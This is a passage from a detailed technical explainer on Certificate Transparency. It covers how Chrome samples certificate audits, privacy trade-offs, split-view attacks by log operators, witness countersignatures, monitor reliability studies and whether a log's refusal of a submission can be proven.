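One audit is enough to expose a missing entry, because the report contains the operator's signed promise to log the certificate. But an attacker who shows the certificate to only 100 carefully chosen people has a 99% chance of avoiding detection, even if they all use browsers that audit.

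The table assumes that every promise in the certificate is broken. If one of two operators keeps its promise, the browser picks the broken promise only half the time. The effective p is then 1/20,000, and it takes about 13,900 exposures to reach an even chance of an audit. The lower chance matters less for the bank in the earlier example, because its monitor can find the false certificate in the honest operator's log.

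### Why real exposures are not independent

A victim who opens the false site 1,000 times does not give the browser 1,000 independent chances to report it. In *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Chrome's original design document, Stark and Thompson (2020) considered having the browser choose at random, on every connection, whether to send a report. Over time, it would then have reported every site that its user visited regularly. They decided that the browser should choose once per certificate and remember the result. At a rate of 1 in 10, someone who visited 100 sites would report about 10 of them, ever.

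The browser ties its decision to the set of promises that would go into the report. Thompson told Lehmkuhl that if a user with the standard setting returns to a site and Chrome picks a different promise from the certificate, this counts as new. A certificate with two promises therefore gets at most two draws while the browser remembers them. For the victim with 1,000 visits, the chance of an audit is then about 0.02%, rather than the 9.5% implied by the table. Lehmkuhl understood from the code that restarting the browser clears this memory, which would allow further draws. Even with two new draws every day for three months, the chance would be about 1.8%.

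Many exposures happen in browsers that never audit, so p in the formula becomes q × p, where q is the share of exposures in browsers that do. If q is one half, 6,931 exposures give a 29% chance of an audit instead of 50%. This correction works for accidents, which affect users more or less at random, but an attacker can choose victims by the software they use. Stark and Thompson warned that an attacker might watch people's traffic, work out who had opted in to reporting, and spare them. Chrome made this harder when it extended auditing to the standard setting, but an attacker who serves the false certificate only to Android phones still faces no Chrome audits.

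The random sample is therefore much better at finding faults than at finding attacks. In November 2024, DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that, in his personal view, the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for noticing unintended misbehaviour by logs. The formula supports both points. Suppose a database fault makes one log lose the entries for 1,000 certificates. Each certificate also carries a promise from a second, healthy log, and each reaches 100 browsers that audit. That makes 100,000 exposures, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance that the browser audits the broken promise. On average, five audits will find a missing entry, and the chance that at least one will is above 99%. The system has also found real faults. Thompson mentioned a missed deadline at the log Sabre 2025h1 as the latest.

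Stark and Thompson claimed, more modestly, that auditing makes it harder for attackers to stay hidden. An attacker has to know how Chrome's auditing works, limit the number of victims, and perhaps control the victims' connections for days. This hardly hinders an attack on a handful of people, because the sample will probably miss the certificate anyway.

### An anonymity set of two

Auditing more often would make a missing entry more likely to be noticed, but the lookups would reveal more about people's browsing. Twenty bits divide all hashes into 2²⁰ groups, or about 1.05 million. With the 5.8 billion certificates of 2022, each group would contain about 5,500, and Google would learn only that the user had visited a site using one of them. The group of possibilities that hides a person's actual choice is called the anonymity set.

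Lehmkuhl, then working on applied cryptography at MIT, found that the set of likely sites is far smaller in practice. In a recent study of web use, more than 95% of page loads went to the million most popular domains. If each of these domains has one certificate, each of the 1.05 million groups contains about one popular site on average. The site the user visited therefore shares its group with about one other popular site and thousands that hardly anyone visits, so Google could usually narrow the visit to two likely candidates.

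DeBlasio accepted that Chrome's team had overlooked this, but he was not very worried. The browser sends no login details or cookies with the lookup, although Google sees the browser's IP address. Lookups are rare, and with two candidates a user can still plausibly deny having visited either. He agreed that the finding rules out a higher sampling rate under the present scheme.

DeBlasio's defence of the lookup's privacy depends on Chrome's low audit rate, which also makes the auditor weak against attacks. To have an even chance of catching a false certificate shown to one person once, Chrome would have to audit half of all exposures, 5,000 times as many as it does now. DeBlasio saw little point in better privacy technology unless it allowed Chrome to detect a single false certificate with high probability.

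### Sampling some sites more often

Lehmkuhl suggested setting the rate according to a site's popularity. With a uniform rate, a site with few visitors has little chance of ever being in the sample. Chrome could keep the rate of 1 in 10,000 for the sites that receive 95% of visits and use 1 in 2,500 for the rest. The average rate would be

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/2,500 ≈ 1/8,700

so the number of audits would grow by about 15%, while unpopular sites would get four times the coverage. For a false certificate in the name of such a site, 1,000 independent exposures would give a 33% chance of an audit instead of 9.5%. With 100 exposures, the chance would still be only about 4%.

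He also suggested raising the rate by several orders of magnitude, but only for popular sites. This would protect most visits against targeted attacks, and the server would only have to search a small database. He thought a workable version might exist, but that its design would depend on Chrome's practical limits.

Both suggestions require a more private lookup and a list of popular sites stored in the browser. They also create a new leak, because if the audit rate depends on a site's popularity, the number of lookups a browser makes indicates how ordinary its user's browsing is. Lehmkuhl proposed keeping the audit rate constant or accepting some leakage.

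### Asking without revealing the question

Most proposals for making lookups more private hide either who is asking or what they are asking about. A proxy hides who is asking by forwarding the browser's question without its address, which protects the user as long as the proxy does not cooperate with the log. Google both runs logs and makes Chrome, so Chrome would need an outside company as its proxy. Meiklejohn and colleagues thought proxies could suit Apple and Brave in the near term, because both already used them for Safe Browsing.

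In 2015 Google tried to send browsers' audits through the domain name system, whose servers translate website names into addresses and so already know which names a user looks up. It gave up the idea because the audits could still reveal new information. A browser audits hours after the visit, when a laptop may have moved from home to an office and may be using a different server, one that did not handle the original lookup. Browsers also look up names in advance for links that the user never follows, so an audit would show which of those sites the user had opened.

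Private information retrieval (PIR) takes the other approach and hides which entry the browser wants. In a simple version, two servers hold identical copies of the log. Suppose a browser wants entry 3 of the eight-entry log. It picks a random set of entries, say 1, 4 and 6, and asks the first server for their exclusive-or, which combines strings of bits so that any string included twice cancels out. It asks the second server for the exclusive-or of 1, 3, 4 and 6. When the browser combines the two answers, entries 1, 4 and 6 cancel and entry 3 remains. Each server receives a set that looks random whichever entry the browser wants, so neither server alone can tell which entry that is.

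This privacy requires a lot of computation, because the servers have to work through a large part of the database to answer each query. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that in a design by Kales, Omolola and Ramacher for 268 million certificates, each query takes about a second of server computation and 6 kilobytes of communication. The two servers must also stay synchronised and belong to parties that do not share what they see. The designers suggested placing the second copy on a competitor's cloud service, which would be expensive.

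The browser also needs the entry's position in the log, because it requests entries by position rather than by hash. In 2022 this was a serious obstacle, because promises did not contain the position. Promises from the newer static-ct-api logs do, which Heimberger cites as one reason to reconsider PIR. Newer PIR schemes also need only one server. In the three she compared, queries range from 37 kilobytes to 3 megabytes, and the two with the smaller queries need several megabytes of additional parameters. *Private SCT Auditing, Revisted* reports that with small changes to the protocol, a private audit takes less than a second and less than 100 kilobytes.

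Even if a browser retrieves an inclusion proof with perfect privacy, the tree head can reveal which certificate it is auditing. The proof is tied to a particular tree head, and the browser must then check that this tree head is consistent with one it already trusts. A dishonest operator could make a separate tree head for each certificate, so that a request for a consistency proof would identify the certificate. An honest operator may cause a milder form of the same problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues queried the logs every 30 seconds for a week in November 2021. In logs for certificates expiring in 2023, the median number of entries added between one tree head and the next was 1.75, so a request about one of those tree heads often narrowed the possibilities to one or two certificates.

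The survey's main criticism is that researchers have concentrated on how a browser can ask about an entry and neglected how it can report what it finds. A browser that privately discovers a missing entry still has to tell someone, and a useful report names the certificate. The zero-knowledge proof of omission by Eskandarian and colleagues protects the user's privacy during reporting, but it does not give investigators enough information to follow up. In Chrome, the user loses that privacy when the browser sends the full report, which seems acceptable because honest logs should almost never cause one.

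Merkle Tree Certificates may make much of this auditing unnecessary, since they contain inclusion proofs. *Private SCT Auditing, Revisted* estimates from log data that a large-scale move to them could cut the number of audits needed by a factor of 1,000. PIR would then be practical for the remaining certificates, which are mainly those that a site needs immediately. Until then, even very efficient private lookups will not raise the chance of detection unless browser makers also increase the sampling rate.

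### Test submissions

Google also checks the logs without involving anyone's browser. Its log policy asks every operator to accept certificates issued under a test root called the Merge Delay Monitor Root. Google can then submit test certificates, collect the promises, and check whether the entries appear in time. Because it knows what it submitted and when, it needs neither a sample nor a private lookup.

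*How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Chrome's monitoring system, Monologue. It checks in near real time and at regular intervals whether each log is available, includes certificates, and has consistent tree heads. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours.

Test submissions are a good way to find general faults. For example, a database that has fallen behind will delay the test entries along with everyone else's. If a log loses 1% of all submissions at random, the detection formula applies again, with p = 0.01 as the chance that a given test entry is lost. After 300 tests, Google has a 95% chance of having seen at least one loss.

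These tests are weak evidence against deliberate omission, because the operator can recognise them by Google's special root. An operator that wants to hide one certificate for a bank can add every test entry on time and omit only that certificate. Its chance of losing a test entry is zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of tests. Google would see the same perfect test record from an honest operator, so it cannot use the record to tell the two apart.

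Google could disguise its tests by using ordinary certificates from public CAs. An operator that left out certificates by some broad rule, such as all those from a certain CA, would then risk omitting a test. Disguise would not help against an operator that had agreed with a CA to leave out a single certificate, because the operator could log every other submission, including Google's tests.

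## Can an operator include an entry and still hide it?

Test submissions and audits of promises establish whether an entry is in the tree. An operator can pass all these checks and still keep the entry from the people who need to read it. Alex Cohn explained how in May 2018, in the mailing-list discussion about deadlines that Joyce had opened. The operator in his thought experiment wants to hide one certificate:

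1. It signs a promise for the certificate and adds the entry on time.
2. It gives a valid inclusion proof to anyone who asks.
3. It returns an error to monitors that try to download the entry, because they would publish what they found.
4. It serves the entry normally to Chrome's compliance checker, which tests only whether the log behaves correctly.

Cohn doubted that Chrome's policy forbade this. Chrome would not catch the operator under its availability rule if it measured availability only from its own checker. A rule against split views might not apply either, because everyone receives the same tree heads.

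### Google's reply

Joyce answered that Google also ran a tool that downloaded and published every log entry, for example on its Transparency Report website. Google would publish the entry if the operator served it to this tool, and would notice if the operator didn't.

However, the tool was not yet downloading Yeti2018, the log whose outage had prompted the discussion. Google had turned on the tool for each log only after Chrome accepted it, and Joyce said the incident showed that it should start when the trial period begins. Google's compliance checker measured only whether tree heads were available, and a replacement that would test every kind of request was still in development.

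The defence also depends on Google continuing to publish what it downloads. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a study of monitoring services, lists the certificate search on Google's Transparency Report site as suspended.

Operators can have good reasons for not serving a monitor. DigiCert's Rowley asked whether a log would count as unavailable to a monitor that DigiCert had blocked for flooding the log with requests. Joyce thought nobody would object to a temporary block on abusive traffic. However, an operator trying to hide an entry could also cite abusive traffic as its reason for blocking a monitor.

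An operator could also claim to have lost the data behind an entry. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a log of people's encryption keys that contains only a hash of each key. If a key is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the operator lost it or is hiding a malicious key. Valsorda's program therefore saves the key before adding the entry.

A monitor can still get the hidden entry's leaf hash from the inclusion proof for a neighbouring entry. If the false certificate turns up later, the monitor can use that hash to identify it as the missing entry, but until then it cannot tell from the hash which site's owner to warn.

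Merkle Tree Certificates allow a quicker response, because a certificate's serial number is determined by its position in the log. The IETF draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) discusses an issuer that hides an entry by "feigning an outage". Browser makers could revoke the hidden certificate by its serial number without having read the certificate.

### Two versions of the log

An operator that withholds an entry leaves a visible gap. It can avoid this by showing monitors a different tree. Suppose the log has eight entries and the root R8, and the ninth is a false certificate with the leaf hash x. The operator also prepares a second version, in which a harmless certificate with the leaf hash y is number nine. It signs both roots:

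- for the victim's software: H(0x01 ‖ R8 ‖ x)
- for monitors: H(0x01 ‖ R8 ‖ y)

The victim's software receives a valid inclusion proof for the false certificate. Monitors can download all nine entries of their version and recompute its root. Both sides can also verify that their tree extends the eight-entry one. The operator has to show each side only its own version from then on, because no later tree head can be consistent with both.

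If a monitor obtains the victim's tree head, it has two conflicting signed roots for a log of nine entries, which prove the split. If the victim's tree head is for a different size, a monitor with a full copy of its own version can calculate that version's root at that size and compare it with the victim's signed root.

An operator colluding with a CA does not need a split view to deceive today's browsers, because they accept a promise to log a certificate without checking the tree. The operator does need one when clients require inclusion proofs, as the Go language's software does for every module it downloads. Treitz and Künnemann note that browsers would gain little from asking for inclusion proofs alone, since a dishonest operator could still show monitors something else. The operator can often recognise monitors because they download every entry, whereas a client asks about one. If monitors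 also asked for inclusion proofs for certificates they already knew, the operator would find it harder to tell them apart from clients.

### Exchanging tree heads

The older remedy for split views is gossip, in which parties compare the tree heads they have received:

1. A browser obtains a tree head and an inclusion proof for the certificate it is using.
2. It passes the tree head to a monitor, directly or through the websites it visits.
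3. The monitor asks the operator for a consistency proof between this tree head and its own.
4. If the operator cannot supply one, the monitor raises an alarm.

A tree head usually reveals less about the user than a certificate does, so browsers can share it more widely. But home routers and firewalls make it hard for browsers to contact one another, and relaying tree heads through websites required a message header that has since been deprecated. Treitz and Künnemann report that gossip was never implemented.

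Gossip also compares tree heads only after the client has accepted the entry, as Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) point out in *Contour*. An attacker who controls the client's connection can block the gossip messages. The proposed protocol kept tree heads in a pool of fixed size and eventually dropped old ones, so the attacker would have to block messages only until the pool dropped the tree head that exposed the attack. The problem is worse for software updates, because a malicious update can switch gossip off on the machine it infects.

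Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn wanted clients to check before installing anything. They proposed that software publishers record their commitments in the Bitcoin blockchain, which they estimated would cost less than $17 a day for the Debian operating system.

### Countersignatures from witnesses

Witnesses also allow a check in advance, without a blockchain. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* and Valsorda describe how they work:

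1. The operator signs a new tree head and sends it to a witness, with a consistency proof from the last tree head that this witness countersigned.
2. The witness checks the proof against the tree head it has stored.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new tree head and returns a dated countersignature.
4. The operator attaches the countersignatures to the tree head and hands it out with its inclusion proofs.
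5. The client accepts an entry only if the tree head has enough countersignatures from witnesses it trusts.

A witness that has countersigned the victim's nine-entry tree will not countersign the monitors' version. The witness needs to store only one tree head per log, so running it takes few resources.

A single countersignature does not rule out a split view, though. It shows only that the operator has not presented one to that witness, as a mailing-list answer from the logging project Sigsum (2022) explains. The operator could send one version of the log to some witnesses and another to the rest. The specification *tlog cosignature* therefore has clients check for a quorum, a minimum number of countersignatures.

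Suppose there are n witnesses, clients require k countersignatures, and monitors require m. At least one witness must have signed for both sides if

k + m > n

In Valsorda's example, clients accept countersignatures from any 3 of 10 witnesses, so monitors need them from at least 8. The IETF draft gives a smaller example, in which browsers accept any one of three countersigners and monitors should check all three.

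The witness common to both sides also has to be honest, so if f witnesses may be dishonest, the condition becomes k + m > n + f. For example, the clients and the monitoring tool of Valsorda's own keyserver, a small public service, both accept countersignatures from two of three witnesses. These are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, which also runs the log. A dishonest Geomys could get Google's countersignature on one version and Mullvad's on the other, and add its own to both. Each version would then have two countersignatures, although both outside witnesses had behaved correctly. Monitors could prevent this by requiring all three.

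Even with honest witnesses, an operator can keep showing monitors an old tree head from before the false entry was added. The old tree head is genuine and consistent with the new one. Valsorda's first version of the monitoring tool did not detect this, and he fixed it with about 15 lines of code that check the dates on the countersignatures.

### Witness networks in 2026

The Witness Network, a public project, maintains lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically, but most public witnesses are still for testing. In April 2026, Google was running a development witness and a staging witness meant to resemble a finished service, but its production witness was not ready. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the service is likely to encounter bugs and that no one is on call to fix them.

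IPng Networks, which also operates certificate logs, had a testing witness and a staging witness in late November 2026. Its Certificate Transparency page describes the production witness as under construction, with no launch date. IPng had tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, so capacity does not seem to be the obstacle.

A count of witnesses can also overstate how many are independent. Transparency.dev reports that custodians had installed 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated computers for countersigning. All of them depend on the reputation of the TrustFabric team, so a client would be wrong to count them as 15 independent witnesses.

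### Which omissions the remedies expose

Gossip and witnesses both compare tree heads, so they cannot reveal an entry that was never in any tree. How they deal with each form of omission is as follows:

| What the operator does | Gossip | Witnesses that check consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a submission | No help | No help |
| Signs a promise but never adds the entry | No help | No help |
| Adds the entry but does not serve its text | No help | No help |
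| Shows monitors an old tree head | Helps if a newer one reaches them | Helps if monitors check the dates |
| Shows clients and monitors different trees | Exposes it afterwards, if messages get through | Prevents it, if enough witnesses are honest |

A client that requires an inclusion proof would reject the certificate in the second row. The witnesses ensure that the proof refers to the same tree monitors see. Their countersignatures also help with late publication. An operator can backdate its own tree head, but an honest witness's date shows when somebody outside first received it.

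An operator can still withhold entries because witnesses do not look at them. Transparency.dev gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. The witness could countersign every tree head even if nobody could download the underlying entries.

A mirror closes this gap by copying the log's entries before it countersigns. Benjamin (2025), in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, explains that browsers could rely on the mirrors for access to the log. If an issuer withholds an entry, the mirrors cannot update their copies and will not countersign, so browsers that require a mirror's countersignature will reject the certificate. If the issuer gives two mirrors different versions, each mirror serves the version it received, and monitors can read both.

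Mirrors cost much more to run than simple witnesses, because each has to store and serve the contents of the log. Waiting for them may also delay certificates. A mirror can have its own outage, real or faked, so the IETF draft recommends availability rules for mirrors and suggests using several.

The draft also describes how an issuer could hide an entry in a separate log. An issuer may start a new numbered log after a failure, so a dishonest one could put an entry in a log numbered far ahead of the current one, where no monitor is looking. Browsers or countersigners can prevent this by accepting only a limited range of log numbers.

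### Finding the guilty party

Detecting a problem does not always show who caused it. In September 2026, Treitz and Künnemann published machine-checked proofs of whom investigators can blame under several designs. They described each party by rules for the messages it may send and receive. The attacker in their model controls the network and can take over CAs, logs or monitors, but cannot forge signatures or break hashes. The Tamarin prover analyzes every possible sequence of events, with any number of participants, and tries either to prove that a property always holds or to find a sequence in which it fails. The proofs took about five hours of computing, and a few needed some work by hand.

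The main property is that a browser accepts a certificate only if the CA has checked that its contents are true. CAs can violate this, so Treitz and Künnemann asked whether each design provides accountability, meaning that after a violation, the evidence must identify everyone whose misconduct caused it and no one who is innocent. If the evidence identifies nobody, there must have been no violation.

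Plain Certificate Transparency meets this standard only if both the log operators and the monitor are honest. If browsers send the monitor the certificates and promises they receive, only the monitor needs to be honest. It can recognise the false certificate and blame the CA that signed it, and it can check the promise against the log and blame the operator for a missing entry. This guarantee covers only the certificates that browsers send, which in Chrome's case are a small random sample.

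Gossip gives a weaker result, because identifying a guilty CA through it still requires an honest log. If a log proves to a browser that a certificate is in its tree, then shows the monitor a tree without it, the monitor discovers the split when it receives the browser's tree head and correctly blames the log's operator. But the tree head does not contain the certificate or the CA's signature, so the monitor cannot tell whether the CA issued a false certificate or the operator hid a legitimate one.

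The evidence must also be genuine. An attacker who could replay an honest log's old answer might make a recent entry appear missing and get the operator blamed. Treitz and Künnemann therefore assume the connection to the log is secure, as Certificate Transparency requires.

All these results also assume a monitor that knows which certificates the site's owner ordered and acts on what it finds. A dishonest monitor can receive a false certificate and do nothing, which the paper calls sleeping on it. If the monitor later claims that it never received the certificate, nobody can prove that it did.

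Treitz and Künnemann added a signed receipt to their model to show that a remedy is possible. The monitor gives the browser this receipt to confirm what the monitor has seen, and the browser can refuse to continue without it. If the site's owner later discovers the false certificate in use, the receipt shows that the monitor ignored the certificate. With the receipt added, their analysis in Tamarin identified the guilty parties even when CAs, logs and monitors could all be dishonest.

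The receipt is only a rough proposal. Someone would still have to discover the false certificate without the monitor's help, and browsers would have to wait for the monitor's answer. The owner could test the monitor by posing as a browser, but this would not show how the monitor treats certificates the owner has never seen.

### Monitors that miss certificates

Monitors can also miss certificates by accident. Most site owners use an outside service, because running a monitor means processing millions of new log entries a day. Sun and colleagues tested six such services from 25 January to 16 March 2020. Every day they searched for the certificates of about 4,000 randomly chosen domains, and they combined the answers into a reference list of 964,050 certificates. They then counted how many each service had left out:

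| Service | Missing at least once | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The first column overstates how badly some services performed. All of crt.sh's gaps were delays of up to six days. Most of SSLMate's came from searches that failed with an explicit error message, so the user knew the results were incomplete. Delays still matter, because an attacker can use a false certificate until the monitor reports it. Censys took up to 15 days, and some certificates took 51 days to appear in Entrust's results.

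The gaps in the second column were more serious, and users had little chance of noticing them. Facebook's service lost certificates when it split long results into pages. Entrust returned at most 5,000 certificates per search, and this limit accounted for 466,828 of the certificates it missed, all belonging to 22 domains. Facebook fixed its fault after Sun and colleagues reported it, but then limited results to the 10,000 oldest certificates, so searches for some large domains returned only expired ones.

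An attacker could exploit some of these faults without help from a log operator. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names. A false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would have worked in a browser but would not have appeared when Facebook's staff searched for their domain in lowercase.

An earlier study by Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined five services and about three million certificates, and reported that between 12.6% and 52.3% were missing. Ayer of SSLMate disputed the findings in his reply to *Reliability of Monitors* (Kimura, 2023), a question to the policy mailing list about possible remedies. He said the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's multi-page results. He also said they had counted as missing both certificates that no browser would accept and precertificates that SSLMate leaves out on purpose because it returns the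 finished certificate. According to Ayer, they could not name one valid certificate that was missing, and he saw no credible evidence of a serious problem.

Ayer was defending his own product, but the later study supports his main point, since SSLMate eventually returned every certificate on the reference list. The study's results for Entrust and Facebook do not support his broader conclusion. The measurements date from 2020, so they are weak evidence of how these services perform now.

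Sun and colleagues recommend that independent "watchers" keep comparing the services' results. Searching all six took less than three minutes per domain, so site owners could do this themselves. But the researchers' program usually discards a certificate as irrelevant if only one or two services return it. In the trial, this removed only misread records and certificates for email. The program could also discard a false certificate designed so that most services miss it, so a site owner would need to check the discarded results too.

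## Can a submitter prove that a log refused its entry?

Unlike a broken promise or a withheld entry, a refused submission leaves nothing with the operator's signature on it. Suppose that a software company sends a record to a log on Monday at 10:00 and gets no answer. The company knows what happened at its own end, but someone who hears the story on Tuesday has three explanations to choose from:

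- The operator received the record and ignored it.
- The network lost the record.
- The company never sent it and is blaming the operator.

The log looks the same in all three cases. The company can show its own record of the attempt, but it could have written that record afterwards.

An unsigned error message is little better than no reply as proof that a log refused an entry. One example is the code "unknownAnchor", which Laurie and colleagues specify for a certificate that does not lead to a CA the log accepts. The encrypted connection assures the submitter that the message came from the operator's server, but it cannot assure anyone else. Both ends of the connection hold the same keys, so the submitter could have used them to forge the reply.

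### Why the submitter cannot insist on a receipt

An obvious remedy is for the operator to sign a receipt for every entry that arrives, whether or not it goes on to accept the entry, but it is hard to get the operator to issue one. Computer scientists call an exchange, such as a record for a receipt, fair if either both sides get what they expected or neither gets anything. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same moment by swapping digital identity cards. Whoever sends a card first may get nothing back.

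A longer protocol does not help. Each message gives something only to the party that receives it, so some message must be the first to give one party everything it wanted. That party can then stop while the other is still waiting. Suppose the company sends only the hash of its record, waits for a signed receipt for the hash, and then sends the record. The operator can read the record, decide to keep it out, and claim that only the hash arrived.

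In 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner proved that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party. Randomised protocols can come close, but they need a great many messages. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar impossibility even for synchronous systems, in which messages arrive within a known time.

A trusted third party solves the strangers' problem by collecting both cards before passing either one on. This would solve only half of the company's problem. If the third party held the record until the operator had signed for it, the operator could not read the record and then deny having received it. But the operator could still decline to take part, and the exchange would count as fair because neither side would get anything. The company needs a third party to testify that the operator had the chance to take the record.

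### Proof and suspicion

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system designed around this limit. Each computer in a network keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and signs for each one. Several other computers act as its witnesses. These witnesses do more than those that countersign tree heads. They fetch the computer's log and replay it through a reference copy of the software to check that the computer sent what an honest one would have sent.

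In Haeberlen and colleagues' system, a witness exposes a computer when the witness holds signed evidence that the computer broke the protocol. Anyone can check the evidence, so the exposure is permanent. If a computer has only left a message unanswered, the witness suspects it until the answer comes. A witness can't expose a computer that ignores messages but never sends a wrong one, because a slow network would look the same. Honest computers can still stop dealing with a suspected computer until it answers.

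The sender of an ignored message gives it to the suspect's witnesses, who pass it on again, so the sender does not have to prove that the suspect received it the first time. An honest computer that missed the message can accept it now. In the software company's case, the operator would get another chance to accept the record today, and nobody would have to settle what happened on Monday.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, later put the distinction into mathematical form. They sort all faults into four classes, according to what a group of honest parties could work out by pooling their evidence against a set of suspects:

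- Commission: the messages that the honest parties can show are enough to prove that at least one suspect broke the rules.
- Omission: the messages are not enough, and the honest parties would also have to know that someone failed to send or receive one.
- Ambiguous: the honest parties know that somebody is at fault, but cannot be sure that it is one of the suspects.
- Non-observable: everything the honest parties have seen is compatible with everyone having behaved correctly.

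Researchers have proved that a system can detect only commission and omission faults. Detecting an omission means only suspecting one for as long as the fault lasts, because the missing message may still arrive.

The class of a refusal depends on who observes it. The company knows that it sent the record, so it sees the missing answer as an omission by the operator. An outsider who hears the company say it sent the record and the operator say nothing came has something closer to an ambiguous case. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov give the example of two computers that should each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which reports the sum. If the reported sum is 23, one of the three must be faulty, but the recipient of the sum can't tell which.

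Detecting omissions also takes more messages than detecting commission faults. In a network of ten computers, of which up to five may be faulty, detecting commission faults takes 7 messages in the worst case for every message of the original protocol, and detecting omissions as well takes 19. If all honest computers must also reach the same verdict, the number stays at 7 for commission faults but rises to 81 when omissions are included, because a suspicion can arise and be dropped after every message, and the honest computers have to notify one another each time.

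### What a time limit changes

These results assume that a message may take any length of time to arrive. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if the limits on transmission and processing times are known, an omission can be detected with certainty after a finite wait. If a message takes at most 2 seconds each way and the operator needs at most 10 seconds to respond, no response after 14 seconds means that the operator has failed. The internet does not guarantee such limits. Even if it did, an outsider who had not seen the company send the record would have to trust the company's claim that it did.

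A log's rules can set a time limit even if the network cannot guarantee that it will be met. The MMD is one such limit, but it starts only when the operator signs a promise. The rules could also limit the time for answering a submission and count every missed answer against the operator, whatever the cause. The operator could then no longer use a slow network as an excuse, but there could still be a dispute over whether a submission was made.

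### Legitimate grounds for refusal

An operator that does answer can often cite a rule to justify a refusal. The specification by Laurie and colleagues requires it to refuse some submissions, such as those where the certificates in the chain are in the wrong order or an intermediate certificate is not marked as allowed to sign others. The operator is not allowed to repair a faulty chain by looking up the right certificates itself. It has broad discretion over other faulty certificates, because the specification does not try to list every possible fault. Even when a submission meets all the criteria, the operator only "should" accept it, a word that in IETF standards allows exceptions.

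Chrome's policy is narrower. Google expects a log to accept certificates from the CAs that Chrome trusts by default on its platforms. An operator that wants to accept fewer CAs has to explain why in its application, and Google may reject the application for that reason. Operators may refuse certificates that were already expired or revoked when submitted, which stops anyone from flooding a log with expired certificates. Each log also covers a fixed range of expiry dates. For example, a log for the first half of 2027 would accept certificates that expire from 1 January up to but not including 1 July, and could reject all others.

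An outsider who later hears of a refusal can check some of these grounds much more easily than others:

| Ground for refusal | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Expiry date outside the log's range | The certificate and the published range |
| CA not on the log's list | A reliable copy of that day's list |
| Certificate already expired | A reliable time of submission |
| Certificate already revoked | The time of submission and the CA's revocation records |
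| Encoding error | The certificate, but the operator may accept or refuse such errors as it likes |
| Too much traffic | The operator's own server data |

Even the case in the second row is harder to prove than it looks, because in the specification by Laurie and colleagues, the operator does not sign its list of accepted CAs. It could show the submitter a list without a certain CA and everyone else a list that includes it.

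### Registration policies for supply chains

SCITT, the supply-chain architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, became an IETF Proposed Standard in June 2026. It requires every log operator to have a registration policy, which sets the rules for accepting entries, even if the policy admits all authenticated submissions. The operator must enter this policy in the log as a signed statement. This improves on an unsigned list because an outsider can see which policy was in force when the operator accepted a given entry.

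Birkholz and colleagues also require operators to publish enough information for auditors to repeat the checks on every statement in the log. Auditors can therefore detect a statement that an operator wrongly admitted, but they can't detect a wrongful refusal, because the refused statement is not in the log.

The operator decides what the policy contains and may change it at any time. The policy that applies is the latest one in the log at the time of registration, not submission. An operator could therefore delay an unwelcome statement, register a stricter policy, and then reject the statement under it. But everyone could see the change in the log, so adopting a vague policy from the start would serve the operator better.

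The companion document *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) defines the messages that submitters and logs exchange. In August 2026 it was in the editors' queue for publication as a standard. One of its error messages has the title "Rejected" and the explanation that the current registration policy does not accept the statement. The message need not name the rule that the statement broke or carry a signature.

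A slow log may reply that registration is under way and give an address where the receipt will appear. If registration then fails, a request to that address returns "404 Not Found", as it would for a submission that never existed. The operator may add a reason but does not have to. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a statement deleted before registration looks the same as one lost to an attack on the connection. They tell submitters who need to know about such losses to check for their receipts. A submitter who checks will notice the loss but cannot show who caused it.

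### How a vague rule covers a selective refusal

Suppose the rules of the software company's log allow the operator to refuse submissions "to protect the stability of the service". The operator refuses the company's record at 10:00 on Monday, and the company finds that the operator accepted 900 other records in the same minute. The operator replies that the server was overloaded and that it had to refuse some submissions. Real logs need such limits, as the rate limits on Sectigo's logs illustrate, and outsiders cannot see which other submissions the operator refused.

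The company can compare its certificate with those in the log, which is a public list of what the operator has accepted. If the operator refuses a certificate for an encoding error and the log contains 800 certificates with the same error, the operator has plainly treated like cases differently. But a rule that leaves the decision to the operator's discretion permits this. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same problem in a storage network whose members declare how much space they will contribute. A freeloader that declares zero commits a detectable fault only if the protocol sets a minimum.

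Repeated attempts can make an excuse implausible. If an overloaded server refused 20% of submissions at random, the chance of it refusing the same record ten times in a row would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. This calculation assumes that the ten refusals are independent, so the company would have to spread its attempts over days rather than send them all during one busy minute. An outsider would also have to believe that the ten attempts took place.

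Availability figures do not help a submitter prove refusal either. An operator that ignores one submission in 10,000 and answers the rest has an availability of 99.99%, above the 99% that Chrome required in 2018. The figure would be the same whether the ignored submissions were random or all came from one company.

### Precise rules and signed refusals

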